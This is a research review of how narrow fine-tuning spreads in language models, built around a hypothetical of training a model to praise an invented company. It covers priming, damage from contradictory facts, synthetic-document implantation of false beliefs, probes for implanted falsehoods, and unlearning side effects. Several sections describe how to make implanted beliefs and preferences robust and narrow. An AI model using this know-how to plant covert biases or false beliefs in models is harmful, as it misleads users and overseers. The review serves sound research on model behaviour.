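Two other experiments used invented names and fewer labelled subjects. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, taught five models facts about 100 made-up people, split into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared one fact, such as being born in Brazil. Four people in each group also had a second, unrelated attribute, such as coding in Assembly. The team then asked the models about this attribute for the other 16.

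Each test ranked the correct answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. A model that had learned only which type of answer to give would average 2. The average was below 2 in 17 of 20 tests with unrelated or deliberately false pairings, so the attribute had usually spread to some extent. When the pairing was true in the real world, such as living in Paris and speaking French, the averages were much better, at 0 to 0.13. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team tried six learning rates and reported the one that did best on the test.

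The attribute also spread in a version with 500 real people, but that test had more groups, more training subjects and a different format, so we can't tell from it whether real names made a difference.

Balesni and colleagues found that models couldn't combine two newly learned facts without writing out the steps. In this experiment they didn't have to, because a shared fact made the people in a group resemble each other. Huang, Zhu and colleagues trace the effect to how a transformer stores its weights. They analysed a one-layer model in which the matrix linking names to answers is the product of two others, as in real transformers. Gradient descent then favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. If the model instead stores the matrix as a single block, gradient descent favours a small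 sum of squared entries.

A matrix with two people shows the difference (the example is simplified and does not come from the paper). The rows are Ann and Bob, and the columns are "lives in Paris" and "codes in Java":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Training sets three of the entries to 1 but includes nothing about the fourth, $x$, which represents Bob's coding. Minimizing the sum of squares, $3 + x^2$, gives $x = 0$, so nothing spreads. Minimizing the nuclear norm gives $x = 1$, where the norm is 2, compared with about 2.24 at $x = 0$. Storing one pattern for both people takes less than storing an exception for Bob, so he gets Ann's attribute.

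The team proves that, for the untrained people, the right answer's lead over each wrong one is at least $\sqrt{m_\text{train}/m_\text{test}}$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Here $m_\text{train}$ and $m_\text{test}$ are the numbers of people in each group with and without a trained attribute, and 1 is the smallest lead for trained answers. The bound is 0.5 with four and 16 people, as in the experiment, and 0.23 with one and 19. In this simplified setting, one labelled person per group is enough for some spread if each group has its own label.

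Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested labels attached to single entities in language models of up to 7 billion weights. They invented eight entities with six made-up properties each. Each entity shared all six with its closest relative and four or two with the others. The models learned these properties from nonsense sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", mixed into ordinary pretraining text. One entity also had an extra property of its own, as did the six entities more distant from it. For the first entity's closest relative, the team compared the probability the model gave to the first entity's extra property with the probabilities it gave to the other six.

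The close relative's property was more likely. This advantage disappeared when the team left out the shared properties. That is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the shared properties differed between the conditions and the names were equally unfamiliar in both. It supports the view that associations guide how a label spreads, whether the model learned them from the web or from sentences invented for the experiment. If an invented company's documents describe it alongside other companies, the model could come to associate them, and praise for the invented company might then spread to the others.

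It is unclear how strong this effect would be in a large model. With the same amount of training data, the advantage was smaller in larger models, which memorised the individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this made it less necessary to store what the entities had in common. But models with more general pretraining showed a larger advantage. The effect and the memorised facts both faded within a few hundred steps once training on the invented sentences stopped. Brindlock's associates exist only in the fine-tuning data, so later training on other material could remove the paths along which praise would spread.

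## What happens when training is surprising or contradicts what the model knows?

Training a model to treat a crab as the emblem of Paris contradicts nothing it learned in pretraining. Training an attitude toward a real company might, because the model may have read a great deal that supports or opposes that attitude. Training can also be surprising without contradicting anything, as praise for the unknown Brindlock might be. One of the two rival views holds that such unfamiliar material spreads more than familiar material, and experiments with surprising texts, unknown facts and false beliefs test this view.

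### One surprising text

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one short text at a time and looked for effects on unrelated answers. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 texts, a dataset they call Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours (such as vermilion), places (Canada), jobs (electrician) or foods (ramen). The 110 texts for each keyword range from true facts, through stories and deliberate falsehoods, to randomly shuffled words.

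One text about hurricanes ends by linking the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this effect *priming*. To measure it, they used sentence openings on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

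$$S_\text{prime} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_\text{after}(w \mid c)}{P_\text{before}(w \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $w$ is the keyword, $c$ is a sentence opening, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ is the average over the openings. A score of 1 means no change on average, and a score of 100 means the keyword became about 100 times as likely. The same ratio for the training text shows how well the model memorised it.

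The researchers trained models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families on each text separately, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data with seven other examples in each batch. They compared eight measures taken before training, including the text's length and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword where it appeared in the text. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little above that.

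All the texts for one keyword share the same sentence openings, and so the same starting probabilities. Differences in how much those texts primed therefore cannot be explained by the fact that a ratio can look dramatic when it starts from a tiny probability. The effect was also visible in what the models wrote, where vermilion displaced answers they had been confident about. Just three presentations of a text, one every 20 batches, were enough for the pattern to appear.

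Priming mostly stayed within the keyword's theme. A text about vermilion had a measurable but much weaker effect on questions about countries or jobs. This resembles the toy model, in which favour toward a name with few associations spreads to everything in its category.

However, the results don't show that unfamiliar *entities* spread more. All 12 keywords are familiar words, and how surprising each one was depended on its context. "Canada" is a likely ending for a sentence about maple syrup and a very unlikely one for a sentence about musical instruments. Similarly, "Apple" is unsurprising after "The best phones come from" but surprising after "The best bread comes from". Before fine-tuning, a model would hardly expect "Brindlock" after either, unless the text had introduced the company a sentence earlier. If the name appears only in the question, and the loss covers only the answer, the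 name's probability plays no direct part in the training. Surprise therefore depends on how an experimenter writes the examples as well as on which entity they are about.

Priming is also a particular kind of spread, in which the trained word appears where it doesn't belong. For example, a primed model could recommend Brindlock when asked about banks or cars without becoming more favorable toward Brindlock's founder.

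### Why surprise might matter, and how to reduce the effect

Sun and colleagues could not establish what causes priming. One natural explanation is that a model has to change more to memorise a surprising word, since raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 takes a larger change than raising it from 1 in 10.

The size of the first training step cannot be the reason. A model gives every possible next word a score, $z$, and converts the scores into probabilities, $p$. With the usual loss, one step pushes the scores in these proportions:

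$$\text{push on } z_\text{target} = 1 - p_\text{target}, \qquad \text{push on } z_i = -p_i \text{ for every other word } i$$

The push on the target word is nearly the same whether its probability is 1 in 10 (0.9) or 1 in 1,000 (0.999). Any effect of surprise would therefore have to build up over many steps, as training keeps pushing toward the word while the word's probability stays low. The evidence for this is mixed. Over the first five steps, priming rose together with memorisation in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

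The team found two remedies, which together cut priming by roughly 50 to 95%. The first, called a stepping stone, is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, one original text says that a ripe banana is mainly vermilion. The new version first describes the banana as a bright red-orange, then names the colour. For the texts that had caused the most priming, rewriting reduced it by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the originals.

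This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed how surprising the texts were and the priming changed too. But the new versions also contain related words that the originals lack, so surprise wasn't the only thing that changed. The team would probably have seen some decline anyway because it chose the worst texts, but plain rewrites of the same texts helped less, and so did adding the logical consequences of the claim.

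The second remedy changes the weights instead of the training text. After training, the researchers compared the weights with their earlier values and undid the largest 8% of the changes. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. When they instead kept only the largest 15% of the changes, both memorisation and priming survived. They can't explain this either. If this also held for attitudes, someone implanting a narrow preference could make it narrower simply by undoing the largest weight changes.

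### Facts the model does not know

Sun and colleagues taught models one text at a time. Other teams fine-tuned models on thousands of unknown facts and measured the effect on known ones. Kaplan and colleagues sorted real facts into known and unknown by questioning the model repeatedly.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled which people a model knew before fine-tuning. They invented 3,000 people with names such as Darreus Hsiao and gave each a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They then continued the pretraining of a small Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of them. Half of the 2,000 supplied known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model. Because all the names come from the same pool, only the earlier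 training separates familiar people from unfamiliar ones. Comparisons of real and made-up names usually lack this control.

The team fine-tuned one copy of the model to answer questions about known people only. In four other copies, they replaced the known people with unknown ones for a single type of question. The table shows accuracy on that type of question for the test people, whom the model knew:

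| Type of question | Known people only | Unknown people for this type |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on questions about real entities fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, while accuracy on the other three types fell by only about 1.5 points on average. The loss was therefore concentrated in one type of question, much as priming was in one theme.

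A few unknown facts could do serious damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Keeping some known facts of that type made the decline much more gradual. Removing the known facts also left the model with fewer examples of that type of question to practise on, which may explain part of the difference. Still, praise for a single invented company is an extreme case of data in which everything of its type is unknown, so adding examples about familiar companies would be a sensible precaution.

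Dang and colleagues then asked whether the damage follows meaning or wording. They trained the model on unknown people in one type of reasoning question and tested it on rewritten versions about known people:

| Test question, compared with the training questions | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Same question | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
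| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

Wording mattered far more. Training on questions about odd numbers hurt the model's answers to "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an even number?" more than its answers to a careful paraphrase of the odd-number question. Likewise, if someone trains an attitude with a fixed sentence such as "Brindlock makes excellent phones", it might spread to other companies mainly in sentences of that form.

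### Two explanations for the damage

Dang and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name when it produced the answer, and its accuracy fell. They suggest that the model relied more on the surrounding words. To counter this, they suggest saving some known facts for the end of training. When known facts made up 20% of the data and came last, accuracy approached that of a model trained on known facts alone. Mixing the same facts throughout training helped much less.

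Kaplan and colleagues locate the problem in the names' internal vectors. They treat the whole model as a lookup table of the kind ROME assumes, with each name as a key. Teaching it that "Bergadena" is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Over many new facts, these small pushes accumulate:

$$\Pr[\text{forget an old fact}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{M\,\overline{\rho^2}/d}}\right)$$

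The function $g$ decreases as the fraction grows. $M$ is the number of new facts, $\overline{\rho^2}$ is the average squared overlap between their keys and the old fact's key, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The margin $m$ is how far the right answer leads its closest competitor. So forgetting should increase with the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones, and decrease when the old fact is firmly established.

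The researchers offer the formula only as a guide to which cases are worse, and their test supported the part about resemblance. Before fine-tuning, the average cosine similarity to real cities was 0.71 for spliced names such as "Bergadena" and 0.45 for random codes. After fine-tuning on ten thousand new facts, accuracy had fallen by 10.3 points with the spliced names and by 2.1 with the codes. The formula also implies that training on an invented name should do little damage to well-established facts about famous entities.

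Kaplan and colleagues also tested a remedy called self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and added a penalty whenever the later model's predictions moved away from the copy's. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. A penalty on changes to the weights did not achieve this. An experimenter who wants to keep a disposition narrow should therefore penalize changes in the model's predictions rather than changes in its weights.

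Another of their experiments casts doubt on the attention explanation. When they trained only the feed-forward blocks, accuracy on other known facts ended at 78.2%, almost the same as the 78.0% after training all the weights. So the damage doesn't require any change to the attention weights. The model's attention to names can still shift, because it depends on vectors that the feed-forward blocks alter, but the shift may be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. Dang and colleagues' own results also suggest this. When they restrained changes in attention, accuracy on questions about real entities improved, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

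In both accounts, the damage spreads through overlap. Kaplan and colleagues varied the names and kept the type of question fixed, while Dang and colleagues varied the wording. Neither kind of overlap requires the model to know anything about the new entity, so training on an invented company could affect others that have similar names or appear in similar sentences.

### New facts and contradictory facts

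A model can learn a fact about an unfamiliar person without giving up any existing belief. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025, *In Praise of Stubbornness*) compared learning such facts with learning contradictory ones. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more, which either described invented people, such as a Sylvan Myrthil whose mother tongue is "Sylvan", or contradicted facts the models already knew.

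Training on facts about invented people left most of the models' earlier knowledge intact, but training on contradictory facts destroyed much of it, including unrelated facts. With full fine-tuning, the models also needed twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictory facts. The longer training doesn't fully explain the damage, because with a lighter method that used the same settings for both kinds of fact, the models learned the contradictory facts less well and still lost the old ones. Confining the changes to rarely used neurons helped protect old knowledge when the models learned new facts, but no choice of neurons solved the problem for contradictory ones.

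*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the same cause at the level of single words. It identifies "confident conflicts" in ordinary fine-tuning data, where the model strongly predicted one word but the text contained another. In these cases, the model's prediction has low entropy, meaning that it is concentrated on few words, and the word in the text has a low probability. Forgetting nearly disappeared when the researchers left out the words that ranked in the lowest 15% on both entropy and probability.

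A word in the Outlandish texts could be surprising because the model strongly predicted a different word or because it had no strong prediction at all. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99% and the training text has "Rome". A single training step pushes "Rome" up by almost 1 and "Paris" down by 0.99. If the model had instead spread its prediction evenly over 10,000 words, the push on "Rome" would be about the same, but no other word would be pushed down by more than 0.0001. Contradiction therefore differs from novelty mainly because training strongly suppresses one particular old answer. The weights that produce a well-learned answer are probably used for many other facts too, which would explain why unrelated knowledge also gets worse.

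These results weaken the rival view, because new names alone did little harm in Clemente and colleagues' experiment. But they don't show that a disposition toward a known entity spreads further. The experiment changed two things at once, since the new facts were about unknown people and the contradictory ones were about people and places the model knew. It didn't test new but compatible facts about something familiar, which is what praise for Apple most resembles.

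### Implanting false beliefs

The false claims in Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, include some that come close to the missing condition. They are mostly about familiar things and vary in how badly they clash with what the model knows:

| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia gave up its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
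| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The team implanted them by synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that could also give Brindlock its biography. For each of 24 claims, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then planned and wrote a wide range of documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revised them for consistency. The team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long and preceded by a fixed tag, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

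They then tested how deeply the model had taken in the claim, which they call belief depth. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The tests for this claim illustrate the three parts of belief depth:

- *Generality.* The model should use the claim when it is relevant but nobody has mentioned it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
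- *Robustness.* The model should stand by the claim under pressure. In one test, the prompt warned it that its recent training contained something false and told it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
- *Internal representation.* A linear classifier, or probe, that separates true from false statements by the model's activations should treat the claim as true.

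Synthetic documents did well on all three, except with egregious claims. A persuasive prompt made the model apply a claim, but the model often dropped it when challenged. AlphaEdit, a recent method that changes single facts in the weights, failed to produce beliefs that carried over to related tasks. This suggests that some of the poor propagation in the ROME and MEMIT experiments came from the methods rather than from a general limit on what training can do.

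After the researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, making it reason for longer also hardly changed its belief in them. It switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Implanted beliefs persisted in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. Facts edited into Baichuan had mostly failed to transfer between languages, so a disposition trained in one language with varied documents may transfer better than those edits did.

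Models believed egregious claims less consistently. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as wrong when asked to find the errors in a text. Egregious claims also needed more varied training documents. For one such claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%, with the same amount of training. For more plausible claims, the smaller set worked about as well. A warning at the top of every document that its content was false weakened only egregious beliefs.

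In a stricter test, researchers checked whether anything inside the model distinguishes implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find the false ones, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The probes' success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims they identified. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have relied on traces of that style.

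How probable a claim was under the original model predicted the outcome of training well. The log-probability that this model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility worked less well.

Training a model to accept one falsehood doesn't necessarily make it accept others. Sutradhar and Roger found that a model trained on documents about one false claim still registered other false claims as false. They measured this by looking for words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the model's middle layers as it processed each claim. They also found that the most plausible claims are not always the easiest to implant. Their own method, which supplies the claim in a tag, worked less well for recent events, because the model had no information about them and tended to attribute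 the claim to the prompt.

### Does surprise increase spread or reduce it?

Sun and colleagues found that improbable words caused more priming, in which a model uses a trained word where it doesn't fit. Slocum and colleagues found that models learned improbable claims less deeply. These results are compatible because priming is a form of spillover, while generality, the use of a claim where it does apply, is closer to propagation. Surprise seems to increase priming and reduce generality, but nobody has measured both on the same material. The experiments also used very different amounts of training. Sun and colleagues presented one text a few dozen times, while Slocum and colleagues needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before most beliefs appeared.

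Some spillover also occurs when the training content isn't very surprising. In early versions of their training, Slocum and colleagues saw models bring up the implanted subject in unrelated answers. For example, a model trained on a fairly plausible false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. The researchers attribute this to narrow training data, which makes the subject too prominent whether or not the story is true. Adding ordinary web pages and the fixed tag greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An experimenter who trains a model to praise a company should therefore count how often the company's name appears in unrelated answers, for both known and invented companies.

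### Attitudes that fit or clash with a reputation

None of these experiments trained a model to favour or distrust anything, so we can only infer what they imply about dispositions. Three hypothetical training runs illustrate what the results would lead us to expect.

In the first case, a developer trains a model to call Toyota's cars reliable. This claim appears many times in the model's earlier training data, and the model already gives the words a fairly high probability. Training would therefore change its weights little and should cause little priming or damage. The attitude would probably persist when challenged, because most of what the model learned earlier supports it. It might also barely differ from the model's original attitude, leaving almost no direct effect against which to measure spread.

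In the second, the developer trains the model to praise the honest accounting of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. The model has a confident expectation of the opposite, so it would probably need more training to reach the same direct effect, and that training would probably do more damage to its other knowledge. The praise could also be brittle, appearing in ordinary answers but disappearing when the user asks the model to examine the company critically. Much of any widespread effect on the model's behaviour could then be interference, so it would not mean that the model had come to favour Enron's executives too.

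The third case is praise for Brindlock, which has no reputation for the praise to fit or contradict. The same was true of the events after the end of Llama's training data, which the model accepted easily and represented much like genuine knowledge. The praise might therefore be fairly robust even though the model knows nothing else about the company. Its side effects would come from the improbable name and the wording of the examples, and would affect other companies in general more than Brindlock's associates.

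The comparison also depends on what the training examples ask for. Simple praise often contradicts nothing the model knows. But if an example asks for the single best phone maker, the model must learn to answer "Brindlock" and suppress "Apple" or "Samsung", which it may have been confident about. Training loyalty through such choices could therefore do the same kind of damage as training on contradictory facts, even though the model knows nothing about Brindlock.

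For this reason, a fair test of Apple against Brindlock must also control for how surprising the training text is. Before training, the experimenter should record the probability of the target words and the entropy of the model's prediction at each of them, then choose examples for which the two companies match on both measures. Otherwise a difference in spread could come from the surprise in the training text rather than from what the model knows about either company.

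## What do deletion experiments show about well-connected entities?

Even if the training texts for Apple and Brindlock were equally surprising, the model would still link Apple to far more things. Experiments that delete knowledge from a model help show whether such links make a change spread further. Researchers call this *unlearning* and mostly study it as a way to remove private or copyrighted material, but it also tests entanglement. Deleting a model's facts about Apple will damage its knowledge of Jobs and Samsung if those facts share weights, but not if the facts about Apple are stored separately.

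The simplest deletion method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of an ordinary training step. Under the one-step formula, a small deletion step therefore weakens whatever a training step on the same text would have strengthened, by about the same amount. Real deletion takes many steps, though, and the two effects may not remain symmetric over that many.

### Deleting facts from an artificial world

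Nobody can list everything a real model knows, so it is hard to measure all the damage from a deletion. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, avoided this problem by training small models only on artificial facts. Their world had 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names. Every sentence had three words, which named a subject, a relation and an object. The models saw a fifth of the possible sentences and could then complete about 99% of all of them.

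The team built two versions of this world. In the even version, any two entities were equally likely to be linked, so all had similar numbers of links. In the uneven version, a few entities had very many links and most had few, as with real people and companies. The researchers then used ROME to delete single facts, by making the model answer with a special "deleted" entity, and measured how far accuracy fell across all the facts:

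| World | Layers in model | Correlation between an entity's links and the damage | Average damage (points) | Largest damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Even | 12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Even | 24 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Uneven | 6 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Uneven | 12 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Uneven | 24 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

The number of links predicted the damage very well in the uneven world. The correlation was weak in the even world, but that result is less informative because the number of links varied little between entities there.

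The paper's subtitle calls these side effects "catastrophic", a strong word for a loss of at most 1.13 percentage points. The average damage was also similar in the two worlds. Takahashi and colleagues argue that even a small share of a real model's knowledge amounts to many facts. But their argument depends on the share staying the same, and any one entity makes up a much smaller part of a real model's knowledge than of a world with 200 entities.

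The correlation may also arise simply because the edit changes other facts about the same subject. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) examined which facts the same kind of edit changed. In the uneven world, the models kept their original answers for only 17% to 48% of the other facts about the edited subject, but for at least 99.8% of the facts about other subjects that used the same relation.

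Deleting a fact about an entity with many links could therefore cause more damage just because the model knows more other facts about that entity. Suppose a model knows 1,000 facts and each deletion ruins half of the subject's remaining ones. Deleting one of 21 facts about an entity would then ruin ten others, or 1% of the total, while deleting one of three would ruin only one other, or 0.1%. Damage would correlate almost perfectly with the number of links, even though no facts about other entities were ruined. ROME makes this pattern likely because its changes depend on the key for the subject's name. The two studies are good evidence that changing one fact about a well-connected entity endangers many other facts about that entity, but weak evidence that the change affects facts about its associates.

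*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, a 2024 study that also used artificial knowledge, found that edits did damage unrelated facts. The damage grew as the edits became more inconsistent with what the model had learned, which again suggests that contradiction is a cause.

### Deleting popular facts from real models

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, tested real facts. They sorted 11,600 questions by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all of them. They then used gradient ascent to delete either the most popular or the least popular tenth. The table shows how much of the correct answers the model could still produce for facts it was supposed to keep:

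| Facts tested | After deleting popular facts | After deleting rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in general | 41% | 87% |
| Facts that share an answer with a deleted one | 56% | 77% |
| Facts that share a subject with a deleted one | 32% | 84% |

Deleting popular facts damaged the models' knowledge far more than deleting less popular ones, including their knowledge of other subjects. One of the damaged models answered "LaBaguette" when asked for the capital of France.

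The rare facts were also mostly new to the model. Before fine-tuning, it scored about 5% on the rarest 15% of questions and 54% on the most popular 15%. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing knowledge from pretraining with knowledge from fine-tuning, which makes it more relevant to Apple and Brindlock than a comparison of fame alone.

The result was reversed with Gemma 7B. Gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts only from 91% to 85%, and the score on the facts to keep did not fall. When rare facts were the target, their score fell from 46% to 25%, and the score on the facts to keep fell by ten points. In this model, popular facts were hard to delete, so trying to delete them did no damage to the facts to keep. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) found a similar pattern in OLMo 7B, using facts that pair two things, such as a country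 and its capital or a book and its author. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot less about pairs that had often occurred together in its pretraining text than about rare pairs.

Gradient ascent itself could explain both outcomes, although nobody seems to have tested this. Each step pushes down the score of the unwanted word in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99%, this factor is only 0.01 at first, but it reaches 0.9 by the time the probability has fallen to 10%. Deleting a well-learned fact therefore starts slowly and then speeds up, whereas ordinary training toward a target slows down. A short run may hardly affect the fact, while a longer one may damage much else because nothing in the method makes the deletion stop.

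Models that process both images and text show a similar gap. *PULSE* (2025) reports that deleting knowledge learned in fine-tuning reduced a model's general ability by at most about 10%, while deleting knowledge learned in pretraining reduced it by over 90%. One suggested reason is that the model had learned in pretraining how the person to be forgotten was related to other entities. But *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that pretrained knowledge also fades much more slowly during deletion, so some of the extra damage may come from the additional training needed to remove it.

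Links between entities are unlikely to be the whole reason. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared deleting 28,600 Wikidata facts directly with deleting them after fine-tuning the model on them. The extra fine-tuning made deletion more stable and let the model retain 10 to 50% more of its other knowledge. The entities were equally famous in both conditions, which differed in how the model had most recently learned the facts.

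### Invented authors affect one another too

An invented name has no links from pretraining, but deleting it can still damage the model. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 made-up authors with varied birthplaces, genres and parents' jobs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on these pairs, then tried to delete 2, 10 or 20 of the authors with four methods.

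The clearest example is the deletion of ten authors from Llama by a method called gradient difference. It combines gradient ascent on the authors to forget with ordinary training on the others:

$$L = -L_\text{forget} + L_\text{keep}$$

As the model lost its knowledge of the ten authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, even though the method kept training it on those authors. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its answers about world facts hardly changed, so the damage was greatest for the material closest to what the team deleted. Some runs severely damaged all these kinds of knowledge, and the models began to write gibberish.

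Maini and colleagues take this as a sign of entanglement. The invented authors had the same profession, appeared in similarly worded questions and were introduced in the same round of fine-tuning. The experiment can't separate these possible causes. But the authors weren't linked the way Apple is linked to Jobs, so the result shows that entities can become entangled without many earlier associations. In the toy model, favour toward Brindlock likewise spread through the category of companies.

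*PreUnlearn* (2026) found the same general pattern. Damage weakened as the tested knowledge became less similar to the deleted material, but it still reached other subject areas. The best predictors of damage compared the material to be deleted with the material tested. To predict whether the treatment of a particular person or company might change, it would thus be more useful to know what that entity has in common with Apple than how famous Apple is.

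### A score that changes sign

Deletion experiments can also show whether facts about well-connected entities are harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied which knowledge survives when a developer tries to delete a whole subject from a model. Their subjects were the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a graph linking entities mentioned in the same chapter or Wikipedia article. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities and the senators graph has 1,550.

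They then gave every prompt $x$ an *entanglement score*:

$$E(x) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,R)}$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of entities named in the prompt, and $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions entity $n$. $R$ is a set of central entities, such as Harry himself, and $\text{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest of them. A prompt that mentions Harry once and a minor character two links away once scores $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72. The score describes the prompt and the source texts, and the model's weights play no part in it. (One prompt in the paper has a score of 71.2, which by this formula would require at least 72 mentions of names, so the team may have calculated frequency differently.)

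The team used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights and two deletion methods. One, which could be called overriding, trains the model to continue the prompts with generic text instead of the facts. The other applies gradient ascent to the facts, with a penalty that keeps the model's other predictions close to the originals. Other language models then judged how much of each response was factual, and the team treats this score as a measure of recall.

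| Condition | Correlation between entanglement score and recall |
|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After overriding | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before deletion, prompts with higher scores produced more factual answers. Overriding weakened this relationship, while gradient ascent reversed it in all eight combinations of model and subject. After gradient ascent, high-scoring prompts were also more likely to produce fabricated answers.

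Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by shared weights. The one-step formula leads to the same idea. Deletion reverses its sign, and the effects of deleting a whole set of facts $F$ on any fact $y$ add up:

$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx -\eta \sum_{x \in F} g_x \cdot g_y$$

A fact about Harry shares weights with many of the others in the set, so nearly every deletion step weakens it, while fewer steps affect a fact about a minor character. Overriding doesn't target the facts directly and may leave most of the paths to them in place. In the largest model, overriding lowered recall about the senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, so it is unsurprising that the original relationship survived there.

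To test whether the score itself affects recall, the team rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts for each subject and gave them to the same models:

| Change to the prompt | Recall after overriding | Recall after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

All four changes went in the direction the correlations predict. But rewriting changes the prompt, not how the model stores the knowledge, so it can't establish that entanglement inside the model caused the result. The new prompts also differed in content. For example, one original mentioned only that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends in a battle. The new version named the spell, two of the friends and the place, which gave the model more facts to repeat. This difference in content could explain much of the rise after overriding, but not why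 the same kind of rewriting lowered recall after gradient ascent.

Two other results fit the reversal less well. After gradient ascent, the high-scoring prompts in their original wording had higher recall than the low-scoring ones (37% against 13%), although a negative correlation suggests the opposite. The team also asked every question in several styles. Prompts that appealed to authority, such as by presenting the user as a Hogwarts official, had the highest average scores, yet they raised recall after gradient ascent in all eight cases, by 5 to 17 points. The negative relationship may therefore hold only among prompts of the same style. It is also weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

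Even with these reservations, the experiment suggests that the effect of entanglement depends on the type of training. The same links can help a fact survive training that overrides the model's answers, but make it more vulnerable to training that targets the facts directly.

### Should adding a disposition behave like deletion?

Training a model to praise Apple resembles overriding more than gradient ascent, because it moves the model toward new text and doesn't have to suppress any facts. If the comparison holds, the model's associations with Apple should survive the training, and the praise could spread through them. Training on choices between companies is closer to gradient ascent, because it also suppresses the rejected answers.

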